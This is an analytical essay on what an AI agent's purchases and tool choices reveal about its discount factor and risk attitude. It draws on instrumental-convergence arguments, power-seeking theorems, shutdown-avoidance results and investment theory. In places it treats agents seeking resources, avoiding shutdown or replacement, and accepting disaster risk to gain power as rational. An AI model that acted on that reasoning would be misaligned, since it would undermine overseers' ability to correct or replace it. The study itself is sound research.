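# What AI agents' acquisitions reveal about time horizon and risk attitude

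## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal, and most goals take resources to reach. Researchers concerned with advanced AI have argued since at least 2008 that agents with very different goals will tend to gather the same resources, such as money, energy and computing power. If they are right, watching an agent gather these resources reveals little about its goal. It may still reveal how far ahead the agent looks and how it treats risk, but that claim needs a separate argument.

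Suppose nobody else knows an agent's final goal, meaning what it values for its own sake. The agent needs computing power and can either rent a machine for a day or buy a server that will run for years. It also has to clear old records out of a database, and can use either a tool that moves them to an archive, from which anyone can restore them, or one that deletes them permanently. The agent buys the server and picks the deletion tool. The server and the tool are both acquisitions, meaning any resource, tool, access or capability that an agent chooses to obtain or keep.

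Agents already face roughly this choice between tools. Many of them reach outside software through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting AI applications to tools. Since a March 2025 revision, developers have been able to label a tool as read-only or destructive. The protocol's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), says that software should by default presume an unlabelled tool can make changes, and that those changes may be destructive. Every label is only a hint, however, and a destructive change can sometimes be reversed, as when a deleted file is restored from a backup in a minute. An irreversible tool is one whose effects or commitments nobody can undo with reasonable effort or expense.

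### Why the goal stays hidden

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", which he defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". One of these is the drive to acquire resources. The standard illustration is a robot that wants to win at chess. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) explained that the robot needs computation to run its algorithms. It would also benefit from money, not because chess itself requires it, but because it could buy chess books and hire tutors. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) gave a more general list of basic resources (space, time, free energy and matter) and argued that having more of them helps with almost any goal.

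Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, named the idea instrumental convergence. He argues that attaining certain means "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many different final goals and in many situations, so we should expect many intelligent agents to pursue them. He meant this to help with prediction, since someone who knows almost nothing about an agent's final goal can still foresee some of what it will try to get. But the same convergence makes it harder to infer an agent's goal from what it acquires. If a chess player, a theorem prover and an agent that calculates the digits of pi would all buy computing power, the purchase doesn't help anyone work out which of them made it. Even an agent with a modest goal may not limit itself to modest acquisitions. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on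 collecting resources to keep checking that there really are 32, provided that it had nothing better to do and gave up nothing that mattered to get the resources.

How far instrumental convergence extends is disputed. The philosopher Gallow considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are unknown to us. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025), Gallow accepts that some means are convergent but does not count power among them. Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is convergent. Money, energy or computing power can make an agent more effective at whatever it sets out to do, and where they do, nearly every goal favours having more. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and then we often can't tell which option confers more power without knowing something about the agent's goal. An agent that finds most outcomes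 close to ideal will want protection against the few bad ones, while an agent that finds most outcomes close to worthless will want to raise the odds of the few good ones. An observer could easily mistake the first agent for a risk-averse one, although its goal alone explains its behaviour.

The thesis also applies best to general-purpose means. Buying a gene sequencer reveals a fair amount about an agent's plans. Acquiring the tool that deletes records may also reveal its goal, because some goals, such as complying with a privacy law or hiding a mistake, require deleting the records. The server is therefore a clearer example of an acquisition that keeps the goal hidden.

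Omohundro says that systems will prefer to get resources sooner because they can then use them for longer, and that an efficiency improvement takes resources once but benefits the system for its whole lifetime. Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal "that extends some way into the future". He also lists a discount rate high enough to discourage investment among the reasons why even a very powerful agent might leave a technology undeveloped. An agent that cared only about the next five minutes would have little use for a server, whatever its goal. Convergence on durable resources, which require a sacrifice now and yield benefits over many later periods, therefore presupposes an agent that gives weight to later periods. Acquiring such resources might thus be evidence of the agent's outlook, even though it doesn't reveal the agent's goal.

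### Discounting, horizon and risk

"Outlook" includes discounting, planning horizon and risk attitude, which are easily confused. Discounting means valuing a reward less the longer it is delayed. Offered one unit of reward now or two units next week, a heavily discounting agent takes the one. The planning horizon is the number of periods ahead at which outcomes still affect the choice. It can be short for reasons unrelated to impatience, since an agent whose project ends on Friday has no use for a server on Saturday. Risk attitude is how an agent ranks a gamble against a sure amount equal to the gamble's average. Offered 50 units for certain or a coin toss that yields either 0 or 100, a risk-averse agent takes the 50, a risk-seeking agent takes the toss, and a risk-neutral agent is indifferent.

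Formal models can separate these. *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (2023) describes an agent by the cost it attaches to outcomes, a probability distribution used in measuring risk, and a discount factor, each of which can vary independently. The paper acknowledges that real decisions typically have a finite horizon, which it represents with the discount factor as a simplification. This is convenient for the modeller, but an impatient agent and an agent with a deadline can behave in much the same way, so an observer may mistake one for the other.

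The usual mathematical setting for such choices is the Markov decision process. Its states are the situations the agent can be in, and its actions are what the agent can do in them. Its transitions give the probability that an action taken in one state leads to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A reward function represents the goal by giving each state a number. In the opening case, the states would include "has a rented machine", "owns a working server" and "owns a broken server". Buying is an action, the chance that the server fails is part of the transitions, and the reward represents whatever the computing is for.

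The remaining ingredient is the discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the value of a reward for each period of delay. The agent then chooses so as to make the expected value of this sum as large as possible, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The agent considers only the next state's reward as γ approaches 0, and becomes farsighted as γ approaches 1. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) removes the reward function from this framework and treats γ as a variable, which makes it possible to prove theorems about what optimal agents do across many possible goals. An observer who knows the environment but not the agent's goal is in a similar position. Turner and colleagues call γ the "discount rate", but Bostrom uses "very high discount rate" to describe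 an impatient agent, whose γ is low.

Small differences in γ matter a great deal once they compound.

| Discount factor per step | Present worth of 1 unit, ten steps away | Present worth of 1 unit, a hundred steps away | Present worth of 1 unit at every step, from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 0.001 | practically 0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | about 0.35 | about 0.00003 | 10 |
| 0.99 | about 0.90 | about 0.37 | 100 |

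The last column, 1/(1 − γ), helps explain whether an agent buys the server or rents. Suppose a step is a day, the agent needs a machine every day, and the server costs as much as thirty days' rent. Owning it saves one day's rent each day for years. An agent with γ = 0.9 values those savings at about ten days' rent, so it keeps renting, while an agent with γ = 0.99 values them at about a hundred days' rent, so it buys.

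However, the buyer of a long-lived server need not be planning years ahead. At a daily γ of 0.99, a reward one year off is worth less than 3% of its face value. That agent buys because the discounted savings cover the price within 36 days, and the server's second year hardly affects its decision. Renting doesn't prove impatience either, since an agent that does not discount at all will rent if it has only twenty days of work to do. Twenty days' rent is less than the purchase price, which equals thirty days' rent.

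Risk makes the choice even harder to interpret, because a server may fail after the agent buys it, but owning one protects the agent if rental prices jump. An observer cannot tell whether a cautious agent would rent or buy without some idea of what the agent believes about failures and prices.

Persistence is also weaker evidence of patience than it seems. Bostrom asks whether an agent that discounts the future exponentially, and can expand through space only at a limited pace, must eventually stop finding expansion worthwhile. It need not, because the resources it would gain a hundred million years from now and the resources it would spend on the probe to fetch them are both discounted by the same factor. Discounting makes an acquisition less attractive the longer the delay between spending resources on it and getting the return. An agent that is still acquiring things after a long time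 therefore reveals nothing about its patience unless the observer also knows how long each acquisition takes to yield a return.

Discounting does not have to follow the powers of γ, either. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) presents that standard form alongside a hyperbolic one, which represents an agent biased towards the present and gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1 + kt) for some positive k. With k = 1, such an agent gives tomorrow's reward half weight, as does an agent with γ = 0.5, so a single choice between today and tomorrow would not distinguish them. Ten steps out, however, the hyperbolic weight is about 0.09 and the exponential weight about 0.001, a ninetyfold difference.

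### What an observation can tell apart

An observation helps to decide between two hypotheses only if it is more probable under one than under the other. The philosopher Ian Hacking made this a principle, the law of likelihood. As *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) paraphrases it, data support one hypothesis over another whenever the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under the first hypothesis divided by their probability under the second, is greater than 1.

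Some invented numbers show why an acquisition can reveal more about an agent's time horizon than about its goal. Suppose a chess-playing agent and a pi-calculating agent would each acquire computing power with probability 0.95. The ratio of these probabilities is 1, so an observer who sees the acquisition learns nothing about which of the two goals the agent has. Now suppose a farsighted agent would buy the server with probability 0.8 and a shortsighted agent with probability 0.1. The ratio is 8. An observer who thought the two equally likely beforehand should now consider farsightedness eight times as likely as shortsightedness. An observer who had good reason to think shortsighted agents twenty times as common should still bet on a shortsighted one after the purchase, but at odds of only 20 to 8.

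Hacking also later noted that the ratio can't be compared across applications as a degree of evidential significance, so an 8 in one setting need not mean the same as an 8 in another. A bigger problem in practice is where the 0.8 and the 0.1 come from. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Inductive Logic*, people in many sciences broadly agree on the likelihoods. For an AI agent, the likelihoods come from a model of how such agents choose, and people can reasonably disagree about that model. If no machine was for rent that day, or if the agent's operator told it to buy, both kinds of agent would have bought the server and the ratio would drop to 1.

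*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) writes out such a model in full. Its agents are more likely to choose actions with higher expected utility but are not certain to choose the best one, and this supplies the probabilities. Each agent has a utility function, beliefs about the world, a strength of discounting, a type (whether it discounts at all and, if so, whether it foresees its own changes of mind) and a level of noise. The method infers all of these together from the observed actions, because what an action implies about one of them depends on what one assumes about the others. *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) poses the closely related problem of estimating both the reward function and γ from a record of states and actions and some prior beliefs.

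The question about the server is whether different discount factors and risk attitudes still predict different acquisitions when the goal can vary freely. The mathematical part of the answer starts with the power-seeking theorems, because they bear on how far the tendency to acquire general-purpose resources itself depends on γ. Investment theory, which follows, explains when durability and reversibility are worth paying for, and covers option value, the gain from being able to decide later, after learning more. Results on what could be inferred from any amount of behaviour come next, and they raise the possibility that patience and caution cannot be separated from the goal. The remaining evidence is observational: discount rates that economists have inferred from people's purchases and payouts, experiments in which language models choose between delays and gambles, and records of what AI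 agents acquire in simulations and in use.

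## What power-seeking theorems say about farsighted agents

Omohundro and Bostrom argued for instrumental convergence in words. Turner and colleagues turned part of the argument into theorems about Markov decision processes, which they revised heavily between versions of their paper. The 2020 version, *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, compared agents at the two extremes of discounting. The 2021 version, presented at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, dropped "farsighted" from its title, and its main results hold either at every value of the discount factor γ or only for an agent that does not discount. An observer trying to infer γ from an acquisition therefore depends mostly on the older results.

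### What POWER measures

Both versions use a quantity called POWER, with capitals to keep it apart from the everyday word. It follows a philosophical tradition in which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. For a single goal, one can measure how well placed an agent is by its optimal value, V*, which is the largest expected discounted reward it could collect from its present state. POWER averages this over many possible goals. For a state s, where R(s) is the reward for being in s itself:

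POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The subtraction removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer affect. Without the factor in front, the measure would grow without limit as γ approaches 1. With both adjustments, POWER is a weighted average of the rewards from the next step onwards, so it lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does.

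If each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, a permanent shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw, because the agent can only stay there. A state from which the agent can move to either of two others and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. With three such options, POWER is 3/4, and with n it is n/(n + 1). Each option adds less than the one before, and the hundredth raises POWER by about 0.0001.

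None of these figures depends on γ, because the agent gets what it wants at the next step and keeps it. Elsewhere γ matters, but farsightedness doesn't raise the POWER of every state. Turner and colleagues describe a state in which the agent can stay put or visit a neighbouring state, from which it has to come straight back. The POWER of this state falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. A fully myopic agent considers only the next step, when it can be in either state. A farsighted agent takes into account that it can be in the neighbouring state only every other step.

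Waiting lowers POWER, and lowers it most for shortsighted agents. If the agent must first pass through a waiting state, the POWER of its position is (1 − γ) times the average reward plus γ times the POWER of the state after the wait. The 2020 paper compares a position from which the agent can go directly to either of two end states, where it stays for good, with a position from which it must wait one step and can then choose among three. The two immediate end states give a POWER of 2/3 at every γ. The three delayed ones give

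(1 − γ) × 1/2 + γ × 3/4 = 1/2 + γ/4,

which exceeds 2/3 only if γ itself exceeds 2/3. Agents with different discount factors therefore disagree about which position is stronger, even though the calculation averages over the same goals for both. A longer wait demands more patience. If the agent had to wait ten steps, the three end states would give more POWER only at a γ above about 0.96.

Computations on grid mazes show the same effect over longer distances. In one maze, at γ = 0.01, an agent's POWER is highest where corridors meet, intermediate along the corridors and lowest at dead ends. Junctions near the edge of the maze score about the same as those near its centre. At γ = 0.99, POWER is highest in a few central cells, from which no part of the maze is very far away. An irregular grid of 220 cells shows a similar shift between γ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99. A shortsighted agent that wanted a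 good position before learning its goal would therefore stop at any nearby junction, while a farsighted one would keep going towards the middle.

### How choices depend on the discount factor

POWER describes how well placed an agent is, but an observer sees only which option the agent picks. The 2020 paper therefore also analyzes the probability that an option is the best one when the reward function is random. It defines instrumental convergence as existing where some of the states an agent could enter next are more likely than others to be the best choice.

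There is no such convergence at γ = 0, where a fully myopic agent moves to whichever next state has the highest reward. If every state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, the agent is equally likely to choose each next state. It is therefore more likely to choose a state from a larger group than from a smaller one. If it would own a server in ten of the eleven states it can reach in one step, it will choose to own a server with probability 10/11, even though it is fully myopic.

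An agent whose discount factor γ is slightly above 0 will make only small sacrifices. With rewards between 0 and 1, the most it could gain later by choosing one option over another is γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.1 this is 0.11, so the agent will never give up more than 0.11 of immediate reward, whatever its goal. At γ = 0.3 the limit is 0.43, and at γ = 0.5 it is 1, the largest immediate sacrifice possible. Turner and colleagues use this bound to show that differences between next states matter less and less as γ approaches 0. They also show that the discount factor affects what is optimal only where the agent can accept less reward now to get more later. Where it can't, patient and impatient agents with the same goal behave identically, so an observer cannot tell them apart.

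For an observer, the most useful theorem in the 2020 paper connects convergence with the discount factor γ. It applies when rewards are independent draws from a single continuous distribution. Under that condition, instrumental convergence exists downstream of a state if and only if, for some course of action from that state, the probability of being optimal changes with γ. As γ approaches 0, all next states become equally likely to be optimal, so if their probabilities differ at some other γ, at least one must have changed. Conversely, a probability that changes with γ cannot equal those of the alternatives at every γ. In this setting, wherever many goals favour the same means, some behaviour is therefore more probable at one discount factor than at another, and observing it is evidence about γ. The theorem does not establish how strong that evidence is or whether it favours a higher or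 lower γ.

The assumption about continuous rewards matters, as one of the paper's examples shows. One route leads straight to an end state, and another leads through a transit state to a choice of two. If rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, the route with two end states is optimal with probability (3 + γ)/6, which rises from 1/2 to 2/3 as γ goes from 0 to 1. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the probability is 14/24 at any γ between 0 and 1. That route is still optimal for more goals than the other, but we can't infer anything about an agent's patience from seeing the agent take it.

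At the other extreme, as γ approaches 1, the agent cares almost only about where it ends up. Each end state is equally likely to be the best, so the probability that a branch is optimal equals its share of the end states. If ten end states lie in one direction and one in the other, the agent goes towards the ten with probability 10/11. This assumes that every course of action worth considering ends in a state where the agent can stay.

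Convergence is therefore stronger at the farsighted end of the scale than at the myopic end. A fully myopic agent has no tendency to prefer one next state to another, while an agent with γ close to 1 favours the branch with more end states in proportion to their number. Between these ends, the tendency depends on the environment and on how rewards are distributed, and Turner and colleagues do not prove that it generally grows with γ. In one of their examples, it rises and then falls. When the probability that a reward falls below x is x², one of two routes in a small environment is optimal with probability (10 + 3γ − 3γ²)/20. This is 1/2 at γ = 0, just under 0.54 at γ = 0.5, and 1/2 again at γ = 1. Seeing an agent take this route would be slight evidence for an intermediate discount factor. If rewards are instead uniformly distributed, the two routes are equally likely to be optimal at every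 γ.

### What the 2021 version adds

The NeurIPS paper uses a symmetry argument instead of assuming independent rewards. In a simple example, an agent can enter a room on its left or one on its right, and the right room contains a copy of everything in the left room and more. Swapping the rewards of matching states turns any reward function that favours left into one that favours right. So among all the ways of reassigning the same rewards to states, right is the better choice at least as often as left. Under suitable conditions, Turner and colleagues prove this both for POWER and for which action is optimal, for every γ from 0 to 1.

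The symmetry result holds at every discount factor γ, so it doesn't help to find out which γ an agent has. It establishes the direction of a tendency but not its size, and at γ = 0 the tendency may be only a tie. Most goals would lead an agent to take the larger room at any γ, and the theorem doesn't imply that a patient agent is more likely to do so than an impatient one.

The paper also has results that need less exact symmetry, for an agent with γ = 1, which maximises its long-run average reward. Such an agent tends to end up in whichever part of the environment offers more ways of spending the long run. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a "game over" state that never changes, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. For most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, the agent does better in the long run by not dying immediately.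 Since POWER varies continuously with γ, an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at values close enough to 1. The paper leaves it to future work to connect which actions are optimal at γ = 1 with which are optimal just below it. It only conjectures that agents with γ near 1 will accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Farsighted agents also don't always move towards greater POWER. In one of the paper's environments, one move leads towards three states where the agent could settle in the long run, and another leads towards only two of them. At γ = 1 the POWER of the positions is 3/4 and 2/3, yet with independent uniform rewards the move towards greater POWER is optimal only a third of the time. An agent whose favourite state is one of the two has no reason to detour past the third. An observer who expected farsighted agents to move towards the greatest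 POWER would mistake most of them for shortsighted ones in this environment.

The NeurIPS paper also shows that if an agent can move between two states in a single step in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. This limit is 0.5 at γ = 0.5 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. For a farsighted agent, a move that it can undo in one step therefore hardly changes its POWER, and only moves that are harder to undo can make a large difference. The paper predicts that an optimal robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because doing so strictly reduces what it can do later. By the same reasoning, an agent that doesn't need the old records gone for good should prefer the archive tool to permanent deletion. This applies to an agent acting alone. When other agents respond to its choices, having fewer options can help. For example, a car buyer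 can get a better price by making a credible public commitment to pay no more than $5,000.

### From a branch to a likelihood ratio

The 2020 results supply the probabilities an observer needs to estimate γ from a choice. In an invented example, an agent faces a fork where each branch begins with a separate transit state that the agent leaves after one step. The larger branch then offers ten end states, and the smaller leads to only one. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from between 0 and 1. Apart from the 10/11, the figures that follow were calculated for this example and do not come from a published paper.

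A fully myopic agent compares only the two transit states, so it takes the larger branch with probability 1/2. An agent with γ close to 1 takes it with probability 10/11. The ratio of these probabilities is 20/11, so seeing an agent take the larger branch is evidence for farsightedness of about 1.8 to 1. Adding end states to that branch adds little to this evidence, because the farsighted agent's probability of taking it cannot exceed 1. Even with a million end states, the ratio would stay below 2 to 1.

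Turning down the larger branch is more informative than taking it. A fully myopic agent turns it down with probability 1/2 and a farsighted one with probability 1/11, so a refusal favours myopia by 5.5 to 1. If an agent took the larger branch at three unrelated forks of this kind, the ratios would multiply to about 6 to 1 for farsightedness. A refusal at a fourth fork would reduce that to about 1.1 to 1.

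The evidence becomes much stronger when entering the larger branch reduces immediate reward. Suppose the loss is 0.5. A fully myopic agent then takes the branch only if the branch's transit state is better than the other by more than 0.5, which has probability 0.125. An agent with γ close enough to 1 ignores a single loss of this size and still takes the branch with probability 10/11. The ratio rises to about 7 to 1. With a loss of 0.8, the myopic probability would be 0.02 and the ratio about 45 to 1.

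Few real agents are likely to be fully myopic or perfectly farsighted, so the values in between matter too.

| Discount factor | Probability of taking the larger branch if it is free | Probability if it costs 0.5 now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| approaching 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Most of the change happens below γ = 0.9. Even when the agent gives up 0.5 reward to take the branch, taking it favours a γ near 1 over a γ of 0.5 by only about 2 to 1, and over a γ of 0.9 by less than 1.1 to 1. Such an acquisition is good evidence against extreme myopia, but it barely distinguishes an agent that looks ten steps ahead from one that looks a thousand steps ahead.

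To separate those, the observer needs an acquisition with a longer wait. Suppose an agent gives up a steady reward of 0.5 per step and then receives nothing for twenty steps. Even if it then collected the maximum reward of 1 at every step forever, the exchange would be worthwhile only if γ²⁰ were greater than 0.5, which requires a γ above about 0.966. This lower bound holds for every goal whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the observer doesn't have to count end states. But to set the 0.5 figure, the observer must know how much the agent values what it gives up, and behaviour alone may not reveal that. The price of a durable asset is a more practical measure of sacrifice, though only if the agent has a use for the money.

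All of this assumes that the agent knows what each branch contains. Turner and colleagues give an example in which an agent has an enormous number of actions, nearly all of which lead to the same few places. Two other end states can each be reached by only one action, and an agent that learns by trial and error is very unlikely to find them. The branch that contains them offers more to an agent that can plan perfectly and less to one that can't. An agent that passed up this branch could therefore look shortsighted when it just didn't know what the branch contained. They define a version of POWER for agents that can't plan perfectly, based on the best course of action each one knows about.

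### Objections

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that leading formal and informal arguments fail to show that AI agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Inferring an agent's time horizon or risk attitude from its acquisition of servers and deletion tools requires a much weaker claim, but two of Thorstad's objections also apply to that inference.

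The symmetry results concern what happens when an agent's rewards are reassigned among states, and Thorstad doubts that this reveals much about any actual agent. He describes an agent that values being shut down at 3, two states in one room at 2 each and two states in another room at 1 each. Many reassignments of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Being able to write down the reverse assignment easily gives us no reason to think that he could easily have ended up with it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of reassignments that favour crime, but it does not make him any more likely to commit a crime.

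Turner and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that some reassignments may be more likely in practice than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking. How much the objection weakens the inference depends on how much immediate reward an agent gives up to make the acquisition. Suppose training has made half of all agents prefer the single end state in the smaller branch to each of the other ten, while their rewards for the transit states remain random. A farsighted agent now takes the larger branch with probability 5/11, or about 0.45, and a fully myopic one still takes it with probability 0.5. If the larger branch requires no sacrifice, taking it is very slight evidence of myopia. If it requires giving up 0.5 in immediate reward, taking it still favours farsightedness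 by about 3.6 to 1, because a myopic agent will rarely accept that loss. The argument from the number of end states relies on assumptions about goals that training can overturn, whereas an immediate sacrifice is hard to explain without some concern for the future.

Thorstad's other relevant objection is the Dreamland problem, which replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave the network. The states stand for harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the symmetry theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Developers could then avert the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Replying that a sophisticated agent would see that these states are all much the same means giving up the counting that made shutdown look unattractive.

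The fork has the same weakness. An observer who redescribed the single end state as ten slightly different ones would lower the farsighted probability from 10/11 to 1/2, and the evidence would vanish although nothing in the world had changed. This happens because the calculation treats the rewards of the ten new states as independent. If the agent values all ten alike, they count as one, and the probability returns to 10/11. The observer should therefore count end states as different only if the agent might value them differently. This rule is sensible, but applying it takes some knowledge of the agent's goals, which the observer was assumed not to have.

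Refusals also need careful interpretation because, as Thorstad points out, an agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful. He would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The 5.5 to 1 ratio in favour of myopia assumes that the agent could object only to the larger branch's transit state and end states. A very patient agent might also leave a resource alone because taking it would hurt someone.

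The theorems of Turner and colleagues assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards. Tarsney drops this assumption. Tarsney's agents have no discount factor and instead attach a utility to each final outcome of a decision tree. Tarsney compares options by the lotteries, or probability distributions over final outcomes, that they make available. If one option offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, an agent with a random goal is more likely to choose the option with more lotteries. If that option extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as money or computing power might, an agent with practically any goal will choose it, though Tarsney grants that real resources fit this description only with considerable idealisation.

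Having more options does not by itself make an action more attractive. In one of Tarsney's examples, going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down lets the agent choose between a lottery with the chances of A and B swapped and one that raises the chance of B to 2/3. If we ignore which outcome is which, going down gives the agent more power over what happens. But an agent that prefers A to B will always go up, and one that prefers B to A will always go down and pick the lottery with the 2/3 chance, so adding that lottery doesn't change which agents go down. Tarsney also proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options. When two options are unranked, an observer who doesn't know the agent's goal cannot compute a likelihood ratio. Tarsney expects ranking options by power to be more useful for predicting agents that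 have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

The same framework shows why a gamble for resources is poor evidence about risk attitude. Tarsney considers an agent that can accept its present prospects or try for a more powerful position at some risk of a bad outcome. If the new position extends its range of lotteries in every direction, any agent that maximises expected utility will take the gamble when the risk is small enough. Suppose an agent values its present prospects at 0.6, the more powerful position at 0.9 and the bad outcome at 0. It should accept any risk below one in three, since a two-thirds chance of 0.9 is worth 0.6. This agent could accept a 30% risk of disaster to get hold of a server without being reckless, because the gamble maximises its expected utility.

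Gallow's paper "Instrumental Divergence" questions whether such results are interesting. In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Gallow points out that if we define power as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without incurring costs, power is useful by definition, since an ability that costs nothing can't leave an agent worse off. Tarsney replies that the results also show what an agent may give up or risk for power, and that survival and information arguably count as power in this sense. Gallow's point is a useful warning for inferring γ, because only free acquisitions are certain to be convergent, and at the fork a free acquisition could never favour farsightedness by as much as 2 to 1.

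Gallow's formal work finds some bias towards keeping options open. According to Thorstad, Gallow adds that this is not a bias towards making those options as likely as possible to remain. For example, an agent might decline to delete its only copy of some data but not make a second copy. The refusal to delete would fit the theorems well, and the lack of a second copy would not contradict them.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues described so far concern optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe. Turner and colleagues caution that many real tasks are only partially observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later replaced optimality with the weaker requirement that changing an agent's parameters can redirect it towards different outcomes, and they argue that this is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies. Krakovna and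 Kramar (2023) consider the goals that remain compatible with the rewards an agent received in training, and show that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent with one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Restricting attention to such goals partly answers Thorstad's complaint about arbitrary reassignments, because training has already ruled out many of them. The 10/11 came from counting end states as if every goal were equally likely. For a trained agent, the corresponding figure would depend on how training had shaped its goals, so an observer would need to know that as well.

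## What investment theory says about durable resources and reversible tools

At the fork with ten end states, the strength of the evidence depended on a count that an observer could dispute. A purchase avoids this problem because its price and the savings it brings are both amounts of money. Economists use discounting to decide whether a durable resource is worth its price. An observer can start from the purchase and use the same calculation to work out how patient the buyer must be.

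### What a purchase implies about patience

Suppose a server costs 100 today, saves the agent 12 in rent at the end of each of the next 20 periods, and is then worthless. An agent with discount factor γ values the savings at

12 × (γ + γ² + … + γ²⁰) = 12 × γ(1 − γ²⁰)/(1 − γ).

This comes to about 95 at γ = 0.90 and about 103 at γ = 0.91, and it equals the price at γ ≈ 0.9065. Economists more often use a discount rate r, where γ = 1/(1 + r), which puts the break-even point at about 10.3% per period. An agent that buys the server therefore has a discount rate below that point, and one that declines has a higher rate.

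That reasoning assumes the agent expects to use the server for all 20 periods. Without discounting, eight periods of use would save 96, and nine would save 108. So a purchase means that γ is above about 0.907 if the agent expects all 20 periods of use, or that the agent expects at least nine periods if it doesn't discount. An agent that both discounts and expects to stop early needs a higher γ or a longer period of use than these figures.

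Even if the server lasted forever, the break-even γ would fall only to about 0.893. The size of the savings matters much more than the server's lifespan. An agent that buys when the server saves 20 per period need only have a γ above 0.84, while one that buys when it saves 6 must have a γ above 0.98. An observer therefore learns more about γ from a purchase when the savings are small, and can bound γ from both sides by varying the terms. For example, an agent that buys at a saving of 12 but declines at 10 has a γ between about 0.907 and 0.928. Economists have estimated people's discount rates from choices of this kind.

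The bound also assumes that the agent pays with money it could use for something else now. If it can borrow at 5%, the savings are worth about 150 to a lender. Even a very impatient agent would borrow against them, buy the server for 100 and spend the other 50 at once. If the agent is instead spending an equipment budget that its operator will otherwise take back, it gives up nothing by buying. The purchase doesn't put any limit on γ in either case.

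### Impatience or an expected end

An agent may also give little weight to the future because it doesn't expect to be around. The hazard rate is the probability per period that the agent, or its use of the resource, comes to an end. Let h be the hazard rate, and let β be the agent's pure patience, meaning the factor it would apply to each period of delay if it were certain to continue. A saving t periods away is then worth βᵗ(1 − h)ᵗ of its face value, so the agent behaves as if its discount factor were

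effective γ = β(1 − h).

An agent that is certain to continue breaks even on the server if its β is 0.9065. An agent that doesn't discount at all breaks even if it expects a 9.35% chance of replacement in each period, because it will then collect 8⅓ of the 20 savings on average, and at 12 each these total 100. An agent with β = 0.95 breaks even if that chance is about 4.6%.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) states this equivalence for Markov decision processes in general. Every course of action has the same value for an agent that discounts by γ in a safe environment as for an agent that does not discount but has a 1 − γ chance of dying at each step. The two agents therefore rank all their options identically, and an observer could not tell them apart from any number of choices in those environments.

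To tell the two agents apart, the observer has to change the hazard of replacement. Suppose the operator credibly guarantees each agent 20 periods of operation. The agent that feared replacement now values the server's savings at 240 instead of 100 and buys readily, while the impatient agent, which never expected to be replaced, would still only break even. If both already owned a server, the first would pay up to 140 for the guarantee and the second would pay nothing. This test works only if replacement threatens something the agent cares about. If the agent wants a project to succeed and expects its replacement to inherit both the project and the server, it has no reason to discount the savings for the chance of being replaced.

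All this assumes the agent knows the hazard rate. If the rate is known and constant, a risk-neutral agent should discount exponentially. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that an agent unsure of the rate should instead discount steeply at first and more gently later, because surviving for a while is evidence that the hazard is low.

For example, suppose an agent thinks its chance of surviving each day is equally likely to be 50% or 99%. Its chance of surviving the first day is 74.5%, so waiting a day reduces a reward's expected value by about a quarter. If it is still running on day ten, its daily chance of survival is almost certainly 99%, and waiting another day reduces the value by only about 1%. Fedus and colleagues describe people who would take $1 million now over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would take $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million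 in 365. This agent would make the same choices because of one fixed belief about its chances of survival, without any impatience, even though the choices look like a change of mind about waiting.

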